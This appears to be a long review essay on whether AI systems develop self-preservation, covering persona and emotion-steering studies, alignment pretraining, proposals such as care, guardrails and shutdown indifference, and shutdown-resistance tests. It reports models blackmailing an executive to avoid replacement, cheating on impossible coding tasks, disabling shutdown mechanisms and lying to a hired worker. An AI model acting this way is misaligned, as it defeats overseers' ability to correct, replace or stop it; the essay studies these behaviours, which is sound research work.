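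Buyers don't always want what is good for them. Hendrycks suggests that people may protect an AI that pleads with them not to turn it off, whether or not it feels anything. If companies noticed that such pleas kept customers subscribed, they could deliberately breed AIs for self-preservation. This would be domestication in Boudry's sense, and he would blame the harm on human motives such as profit, but the AI would still try to talk its owner out of deleting it.

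Boudry and Friederich's main evidence that competition can favour safety comes from aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious accident can ruin one. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because people use it for many things and its designers don't fully understand how it works.

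In aviation, the people who choose are also at risk, and everyone can see a crash. A market works like a careful breeder when buyers can see a fault and suffer from it. It offers much less protection against faults that stay hidden until a system is widely used, or that mostly harm people other than the buyer. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, which suggests that companies select for good behaviour. But the scores don't measure how the models behave where nobody tests them, and competition between laboratories may leave less time to find out.

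The market would become more like an ecosystem if AI systems took over designing and choosing their successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would then be blind, because intelligent systems would plan their own improvement. But planned breeding produced docile dogs only because the breeders wanted them, and AIs that planned their own evolution might not want docile successors.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to be able to recognise when a system is leaving the breeder scenario. They would assess whether it can create new copies of itself, pass on its memories or code, produce variants, face pressures that favour some variants over others, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. By these criteria, a chatbot that runs only on its developer's machines and forgets each conversation is far from forming a lineage.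 An agent that rents its own servers, rewrites its own instructions and stays online only while it earns enough to pay for them would meet all five. Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and stop agents from acquiring computing power by themselves.

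## The view that AI learns human drives from human writing

Selection takes many generations of competing systems to produce a drive, but a language model could learn one from human writing in a single training run. The people who wrote its training text fear death and compete for status, and they write about both at length. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that self-preservation in current models is most likely a statistical pattern learned from such text, because these models don't yet work out for themselves that survival would serve their goals.

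A model might copy the people in its training text, or it might copy fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Removing every story about evil robots would not remove a fear of death that the model had learned from novels and diaries.

### From predicting text to taking action

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how AI could learn human drives from human writing. In its example story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict the next sentence well, a network has to represent David's ambition, which will lead him to write a lukewarm reference. In pretraining, the network learns to do this for a huge range of characters, including fictional AI systems.

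The developer then trains the network to be an assistant, mostly by shaping one character. When a user asks a question, the network still continues a document, but the document is now a dialogue in which it predicts what "the Assistant" would write next. Marks and colleagues think that rewarding an answer also shifts the network towards the kind of character who would give it.

When the model works as an agent, a computer carries out some of the text it produces as commands. Suppose the network represents the Assistant as someone who fears deletion. If an email announces that the Assistant will be deleted, the most probable continuation may be an attempt to prevent the deletion, even if training never rewarded one.

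The general idea dates to at least 2022, when the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, which can produce characters with aims without sharing those aims. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-playing. More recent experiments have made the idea easier to test.

AI models seem to copy both people and fictional machines. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic's training probably did not reward a wish to make paperclips, but this is the standard goal in stories about AI takeover.

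In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to put security flaws into computer code, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious person is more likely than a helpful one to secretly sabotage code, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. Similar training didn't have this effect when the prompts included an open request for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice. Writing insecure code doesn't require a desire for dominance, so that desire probably came with the malicious character.

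### Desperation and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a character's emotions affect what a model does. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt each emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then found the pattern for each emotion by comparing its activity with the average for all of them. They could strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model was running.

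They then gave an early version of the model a staged job at a company. Its emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. (The finished version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.)

| Change to the network's activity | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
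| Stronger "desperate" pattern | 72% |
| Weaker "calm" pattern | 66% |
| Weaker "desperate" or stronger "calm" pattern | 0% |

In one run with added desperation, the model wrote that threatening the executive was "my only chance to survive". The emails and the model's instructions were the same in every row, so the changes to the emotion patterns caused the difference.

This doesn't mean the "desperate" pattern is a fear of death, because it also affected the model's behavior when nobody had threatened to replace it. In programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, turning the pattern from its weakest setting to its strongest raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Desperation seems to make drastic measures more likely under many kinds of pressure. In the programming example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign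 of desperation, so a person reading it could have missed the cause.

A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. An agent calculating how to survive would have kept the secret, but a furious person might well reveal it.

The emotion patterns seem to come largely from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues measured them just before the model's replies, and the measurements from before and after assistant training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. But the model expressed unease about its own end only after assistant training, which simple inheritance wouldn't predict. When asked about possibly being retired by Anthropic, the pretrained network answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished model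 described "something unsettling about obsolescence". The pretrained network may have been imitating earlier chatbots, which often deny having feelings.

The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

### Changing what a model reads

If models learn self-protection from their training text, training them on different text should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. The documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version's training text and well in the other's.

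The researchers then described a situation to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The bad action was often a way to avoid shutdown, gain resources or preserve the model's goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
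| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is only weak evidence that writing on the web inclines models to seek power. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain as random choice, and the 6% shows that the effect extended to situations the documents had not covered. Removing discussion of AI helped less. It also left all the stories about humans in place, so this experiment tests what models learn from writing about fictional and real AI, not whether they inherit people's fear of death.

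The benefit lasted through a further round of assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour away later. If so, early training on such examples doesn't necessarily produce a bad assistant.

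Choosing between two written options is a much simpler test than working as an agent with tools, which these small models couldn't do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied much more capable models that had blackmailed people in staged tests. It concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a story behaves.

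To change those expectations, they trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Blackmail fell from 65% of runs to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an AI on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations closely resembling those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. This is what we would expect if training shapes a character, since someone who gives thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas will probably handle their own better.

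Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That claim is stronger than the experiments support. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good stories reduce blackmail, but a remedy can work without its absence having caused the problem, as aspirin does for headaches. To show that science fiction was to blame, someone would have to train a Claude model without it and run the same tests. Tice and colleagues came closer to this with their filtering experiment, which found a moderate effect in a much smaller model.

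### Side effects of training on something else

*Consciousness Cluster* describes an experiment that changed a model's attitude to shutdown using training examples that didn't mention shutdown. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be a conscious AI with feelings. They tested it on 20 preferences that the examples had not covered. They found that the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed a desire for a lasting memory and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. Two openly available models changed in the same direction, but less.

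People who value their own minds often want these things too, so the result fits the idea that traits come in bundles. But the researchers saw no clear increase in any wish for a physical body, so the bundle was selective. Most of the evidence also concerns what the models said. They kept helping with tasks and acted on their new preferences only when invited to, for example when asked to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning.

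Training on the same text may not produce the same character in every model. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes training several models on text about autonomy and self-preservation. Traits such as accuracy under pressure and a tendency to agree with the user did not change in the same way across the models.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used an automated search to find ordinary-looking training data that changes a model in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that produced one or more of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who predicted the effects only a little better than chance. About 43 of the 64 (67%) produced shutdown resistance, although the search had aimed for it in only eight.

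Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the small model they used more willing to answer questions about shutdown. Before the training, it often met them with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Afterwards it was readier to answer, and some of its answers expressed resistance. On this explanation, the new data didn't create a survival instinct, although it may have exposed one left by pretraining. The tests covered only single written replies, and some of the effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, so the results don't establish that almost any training brings out such an instinct.

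### How the predictions differ from those of instrumental convergence

If language models protect themselves for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot, their behaviour should depend on the job, the risk of shutdown and the drawbacks of resisting. If they learned self-protection from human writing, their behaviour should also depend on other things.

| Change | If self-protection is a means to a goal | If the model learned it from text |
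|---|---|---|
| The AI gets a different name or personality but the same job | Little effect, unless its goals also change | Possibly a large effect |
| The situation reads more like a thriller | Little effect, if the real stakes stay the same | More drastic behaviour |
| The AI has no unfinished work | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| Developers add stories about AI that accepts shutdown | Little effect, unless the stories change its goals | Less resistance |

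Kutasov and colleagues ran a test of the first kind. In a scenario that tempted the AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The name doesn't change how useful sabotage is. A supporter of instrumental convergence could reasonably reply that the name Claude brings back the model's trained objections to sabotage, which work like the penalty for disabling the coffee robot's switch. But the supporter would then be accepting that the strength of the penalty depends on which character the model is playing.

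The reasons that models give for blackmail don't show whether they derived self-preservation from their goals or learned it from human writing. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model reasoned that it had to prevent its own decommissioning because otherwise it could no longer serve American interests, its assigned goal. This is almost exactly the coffee robot's argument, and it counts against Mao's claim that current models don't derive such goals. But the model was also trained on many texts in which an AI reasons this way, very likely including Omohundro's and Bostrom's, so it could be repeating what an AI in this position usually says.

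A weakness of the inheritance view is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. Human writing is full of people who cling to life, but it also has martyrs and parents who die for their children. Models also take on some human traits more than others. Sofroniew and colleagues note that Claude often expresses enthusiasm or frustration but seldom hunger or fatigue. To make a prediction, supporters have to say in advance which character a model will play and what that character would do.

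### Whether role-play counts as wanting

Many critics accept that models imitate human motives but say that imitating a motive isn't the same as having one. Quanta Magazine argues this using a well-known story about GPT-4, which got past a test meant to keep out robots by hiring a worker online and claiming to have poor eyesight. The magazine notes that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it an account and the false name Mary Brown. People with poor eyesight often complain about these tests on the web, so the excuse was simply a likely thing for Mary Brown to say.

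This is a good reason not to see the episode as a deliberate scheme by the machine. But as Mitchell warned, role-play can still do harm. An agent playing a blackmailer, for example, may have a working email account.

For safety, it matters more whether the network has aims of its own behind the part it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. The network may be like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims, or like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. If it is like an operating system, giving the Assistant good motives would solve most of the problem. If it is like the alien creature, we could learn little about what it might do from seeing the Assistant behave well.

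They find little sign of an agent with its own plans. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem or pursuing any other aim.

Another of their experiments suggests that the network isn't a neutral operating system either, because the Assistant's preferences affected the user's part of the text. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's next task, with heads for a harmless problem about dice and tails for planning to poison a city's water. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message and fill in the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained network typically gave the two results about equal odds in tests like this.

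### What reinforcement learning might change

Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing human games, so whatever drives their play can't have come from human writing. Language models now also get a lot of reinforcement learning. Their human habits could fade as a result, or the models could acquire new motives that don't belong to any character they learned from human writing.

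Marks and colleagues imagine a company training a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to try out one personality after another until the user stays. The system would then seek attention even though none of its personalities wanted any. Self-preservation could arise in a similar way. If training rewards agents only for finishing long jobs, and interruptions sometimes prevent that, the network might learn to avoid interruptions whichever character it is playing. Better stories about AI might then do little to change this behavior.

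So far there is more speculation than evidence about this. Marks and colleagues say that thinking of models as characters didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but that is an impression, not a measurement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

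Anthropic has used these methods on all its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in the company's staged tests. But the company improved other parts of its training at the same time, so that result doesn't establish how much the stories contributed.

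## Proposals to choose an AI's drives: care, obedience or indifference to shutdown

Anthropic used its stories about admirable AI to try to choose a model's motives instead of leaving them to whatever the model picks up from the web. Researchers disagree about which motives to choose. Hinton wants AI to care about people, LeCun wants it to obey them, Russell wants it to be unsure what they want, and Thornley wants it to have no preference about how long it runs.

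| Proposal | What developers would build in | How | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care (Hinton) | More concern for people than for itself | Not yet known | The system overrules people for their own good |
| Guardrails (LeCun) | Submission to humans, empathy and many simple rules | Fixed terms in the objective that guides its planning | A term measures the wrong thing, or two terms conflict |
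| Uncertainty (Russell) | The aim of giving people what they want, without knowing what that is | It treats human behaviour, including a request to stop, as evidence | It becomes too sure of itself |
| Indifference (Thornley) | No preference between a shorter and a longer run | Training rewards that favour choosing the length at random | It gives up useful work, or the training doesn't carry over to real jobs |

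### Care, on the model of a mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. He expects smart agents to seek control as well as survival, and he thinks a system much smarter than people will get around attempts to keep it submissive. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he chose maternal instincts because a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically.

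He explained his reasoning further in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He has no faith in kill switches, because a system better than people at persuasion could talk the person in charge out of using one. A system able to rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people, but he thinks it wouldn't want to. He said most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer.

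Omohundro's chess robot resists a switch to checkers for the same reason. If agents tend to protect whatever goals they have, a caring goal could be as stable as a harmful one. But a slightly wrong goal would be just as stable, so developers would have to get the goal right before the system could defend it. Hinton seems less sure now. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 he questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that can change its own code.

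The comparison also uses the word "control" loosely, since a baby can get itself fed by crying but can't stop its mother from having it vaccinated. Hinton accepts much of this. In September 2026 he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). His proposal is therefore meant to keep people alive and well after they have lost control, and does little to prevent them from losing it.

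Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, called this idea "the wrong way to frame it" and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI than instil human values. Li gives a good reason to want people to stay in charge, but she doesn't explain how they could stay in charge of something far more intelligent. Shear's partnership would last only if the AI had some reason to go on cooperating, so his proposal still depends on the AI's motives.

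### What it took to make parents care

Hinton cites evolution as evidence that care can be built in. He told Zhao that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and hormones reward her for looking after it. An intelligent animal can evidently have a strong and lasting concern for a helpless one without being persuaded to.

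Natural selection made maternal neglect rarer over a vast number of generations because the young of neglectful mothers died more often. Merely seeming to care didn't keep them alive. A developer who rewards an AI for caring answers is judging only what it writes, and a system can give such answers for reasons other than care. Nor can anyone give a superintelligence power over humanity, discard it if people die, and try again with another.

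Evolved care also has limits. Kin selection favours a mother's care for her own child, but developers would have to supply some other basis for an AI's concern. LeCun notes in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that parental instincts also lead people and many other animals to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is encouraging because it means a drive can extend beyond the cases that selection rewarded, but the extension is unreliable, since a farmer who bottle-feeds one lamb may still eat another.

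Unlike natural selection, developers can choose what a model reads, look inside its network and adjust it directly. Dog breeders produced docile animals with much cruder methods. So the evolution of parental care suggests that care is possible in an AI, but it gives little reason to expect that a few rounds of training that reward nice answers will produce it.

### Built-in guardrails

LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system could act only to achieve objectives people gave it, within fixed guardrails that included submission to humans and empathy. Designers would add many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun says these would serve the same purpose as instincts in animals.

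An earlier design of his shows how this might work. One part of the system perceives the current state of the world, and another predicts the states that possible actions would produce. An "intrinsic cost" module scores those states, and the system chooses actions that keep the cost low in the long run. Designers hard-wire the basic drives into this module. For example, the cost might fall when the system perceives joy in people nearby, which is meant to produce empathy.

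The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes that this is enough. In the empathy example, the module scores the joy that the system perceives, so the system could lower its cost by helping people, but also by pressing them to smile or drugging them. A better planner would find more such methods.

The main guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If a drunk man orders his household robot to hand over the car keys, submission favours obeying and empathy favours refusing. A robot that always puts submission first will hand over the keys. Most people would want it to put empathy first here, but a robot that is allowed to disobey an order for someone's own good might also disobey an order to shut down, if it expects people to be worse off without it.

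LeCun and Hinton disagree most sharply about whether an AI much more intelligent than people would still obey them. In February 2026, LeCun said that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines that may be smarter than their managers but will "do our bidding", according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He pointed out that professors and politicians already work with people smarter than themselves. Hinton thinks it is hopeless to treat a superintelligence as a clever assistant, and he limits his claim about mothers and babies to cases where one side is much more intelligent. The example of human staff doesn't settle the disagreement, because the gap in intelligence is small and employees also need their salaries and have to obey the law. An AI would obey people only if its guardrails worked, which is the point in dispute.

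OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but this has not made LeCun more worried. He told Forlini, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, or closed test environments, were badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but a sandbox restricts a system from outside and doesn't change its drives. The incident also didn't test hard-wired guardrails, because language models learn their restraint in training. It did show that a leading company can leave out a safeguard that looks obvious afterwards, as Russell had predicted in 2019.

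### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason not to disable its off switch, even without a rule against doing so.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a human, who knows which. The average result is 0 if the robot acts at once, and also 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, the human lets it go ahead when the action is good and switches it off when the action is bad, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. The robot does better when the human can stop it, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

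This benefit shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, a good action goes ahead in 90% of cases and a bad one in 10%. Waiting is then worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 1 = 4. At an error rate of 30% it is worth 2, and at 50% it is worth nothing, because the human's decisions are no better than chance.

It also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

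| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In the last column, the human is right 90% of the time, and waiting is better only while the robot is less than 90% confident. In general, the robot defers as long as it thinks the human's judgment is more reliable than its own. Waiting for a perfect human is never worse than acting, but when the robot is 99% confident, waiting gains only 0.1, so even a short delay could outweigh the benefit of asking.

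This isn't a problem if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 95% sure and right only half the time. It calculates an average payoff of 9 for acting at once and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts, although the true averages are 0 for acting and 4 for waiting. The robot has no incentive to let people stop it when it is confident and wrong, which is when they most need to be able to. Rechecking the calculation wouldn't help, because the arithmetic is correct.

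Thorstad regards learning from people's requests as a standard solution to the shutdown problem, but he cites an objection by the philosopher Sven Neth. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth argues that a machine might not value learning and might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

The example also has only one human, whereas different people's preferences can conflict. Hinton told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. If one person asks the machine to stop and another tells it to carry on, it needs more than uncertainty to decide whom to believe. Developers would also still have to make the machine care about satisfying preferences, which is close to what Hinton doesn't know how to do.

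### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such a research agent prefers finding five facts to finding four in the same amount of time, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever happens in them. The proposal does not depend on how the agent assesses human judgment.

Having no preference between the two runs is different from valuing them equally. If an agent valued them equally, one extra fact in favor of either run would tip its choice. Thornley's agent still wouldn't prefer either, so his theorem about useful agents doesn't apply to it.

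The effect is clearest when resisting shutdown takes effort. Suppose an agent collects coins. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 90% chance of a short run with four coins and a 10% chance of a long run with eight. Blocking the switch would reverse those odds, but the effort would leave it with one fewer coin in either case.

- An ordinary agent expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 coins if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6 if it blocks the switch, so it blocks the switch.
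- Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. Three coins are worse than four, and seven are worse than eight, so it leaves the switch alone.

This second calculation also requires the agent to ignore how likely each length is. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent with no preference between lengths will do this under some further conditions. If blocking the switch used up nothing the agent values, the comparison would give it no reason to refrain.

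Thornley and several colleagues published tests of a training method in 2025, and he extended the work with Carissa Cullen and others in 2026. Their agents move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. The reward depends on the share of the coins available for that run length that an agent collects, and it falls if the agent keeps choosing the same length. The researchers score how evenly an agent divides its choices between lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing one length scores 0. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on this measure and on how well they used the time they had. These results are good evidence that the reward works in a small grid, but an agent running a company's servers has many more ways to influence how long it runs.

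Thorstad's main complaint is that the agent performs poorly because it ignores that it could lengthen its run and collect more coins. He compares it to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he would be better off with the money, so he shouldn't pay. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. In one of the grids, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more. Suppose the short run yields one coin and the long run two. An agent that always presses the button gets 2 coins, while one that presses it half the time averages 1.5. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Both agents would still get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length.

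Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax", and he is right that the usefulness score doesn't show it. But the reasoning he criticises also stops the agent from blocking its off switch in the example with four and eight coins. Operators can avoid part of the loss by deciding themselves how long the agent runs, but this is harder when a machine has to look after itself to be useful, as when a delivery robot needs to recharge its battery. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown, which Thorstad suspects pessimists overestimate.

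Mao proposes another kind of indifference, in which an AI values its own operation only to the extent that it helps achieve the AI's goal. An AI that meets this definition can still resist shutdown. Russell's coffee robot values running only as a way to deliver coffee, yet it disables its off switch. Mao therefore adds a separate constraint that would keep the system from considering its own existence when it makes plans.

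### What developers ask of their models

Developers currently ask their models for a mixture of care and obedience. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people and have good values, but for now to put a higher priority on not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop Anthropic from correcting it, retraining it or shutting it down.

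Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident that resisting would do good, because people can't see the evidence behind that confidence. This is meant to cover the situation in which Russell's robot would stop deferring. The constitution acknowledges a drawback, which is that Claude would also not resist when resisting really was the right thing to do.

OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, the company instructed them not to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as ends in themselves. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within limits set by the company and subject to human oversight, and lists care among the other values.

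A model trained towards either document might acquire the attitude the document describes, or might only learn to express it. Mao warns of a system that speaks calmly about being replaced but still prefers to survive, because training has suppressed that preference without removing it. Mao's experiments can't rule this out, because they score the style of 600 pieces of AI-generated text. To tell whether a model has acquired the attitude or only expresses it, researchers have to put the model in a situation where it could prevent its own shutdown.

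## Do AI systems resist being shut down?

Shutdown resistance means failing to stop, or acting to avoid being stopped, when told to shut down. In the best-known test for it, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems in 2025. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

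There are four main explanations for why a model might resist:

- It reasons instrumentally. Like Russell's coffee robot, it works out that it can't finish the job once it is off.
- It imitates what a person or a fictional machine would do when facing death.
- Its instructions are unclear. It has one order to finish and another to stop, and it guesses wrongly which matters more.
- Training has made it persistent. It pushes past whatever interrupts a task, without working out what shutdown would mean.

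### Thirteen models and a maths quiz

A model was counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown mechanism to keep working, and as complying if it let the machine shut down with problems still unsolved. ScienceAlert reports that eight of the 13 models interfered at least once in 1,000 runs when their instructions didn't say how to respond. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad.

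When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5. Grok 4 needed a much stronger instruction:

| What the user's message said about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Three of the explanations predict the high rates in the first row, where the models were told only to solve the problems. The drop to 2% suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear priorities. But Grok 4 still resisted two-thirds of the time when told to "allow it even if this interferes with the task". That instruction is hard to call unclear, so trained persistence explains Grok 4's resistance better.

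One result fits none of the explanations. Developers put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which a model should give more weight than a user's message. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, Grok 4's resistance rose to 97%, and most of the other models also became more likely to resist. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI agents, concludes that an instruction is only one of the things a model weighs. That could explain why models sometimes disobey an instruction, but not why they disobey it more often when it is in the system prompt.

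There is also some evidence that models resist shutdown because they are imitating stories. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the sentence "You will never run again" seemed to make models resist more. The maths problems go unfinished whether or not the model ever runs again, so the sentence should make no difference to a model that resists only in order to finish them. The researchers suggested that such dramatic wording leads models to infer that they are in a story. But models also resisted when the wording made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off, so imitation can't be the whole cause.

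Palisade offers two different explanations for the results, neither of which is a will to live. Its spokesman, Petr Lebedev, told ScienceAlert that a robot sent for coffee looks both ways before crossing the road because it can't bring the coffee if a car hits it. He also blamed reinforcement learning, after which a person announcing a shutdown "just reads like another obstacle". A model that habitually pushes past obstacles might be less sensitive to what is at stake than one that reasons like the robot.

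### What clearer instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Both work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model. They read the model's reasoning to see why it resisted shutdown, then changed the instructions to test their explanation, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
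|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% can't be compared with Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except going straight to the shutdown as a failure. A model that first tried to submit the answers it already had would fail their test but pass Palisade's. Some of the failures were misunderstandings. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to request the next problem.

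In a third of the runs where the model failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among runs where it failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown. In the discussion under the post, one of the investigators compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player would probably assume that the real puzzle was how to take the key and keep playing.

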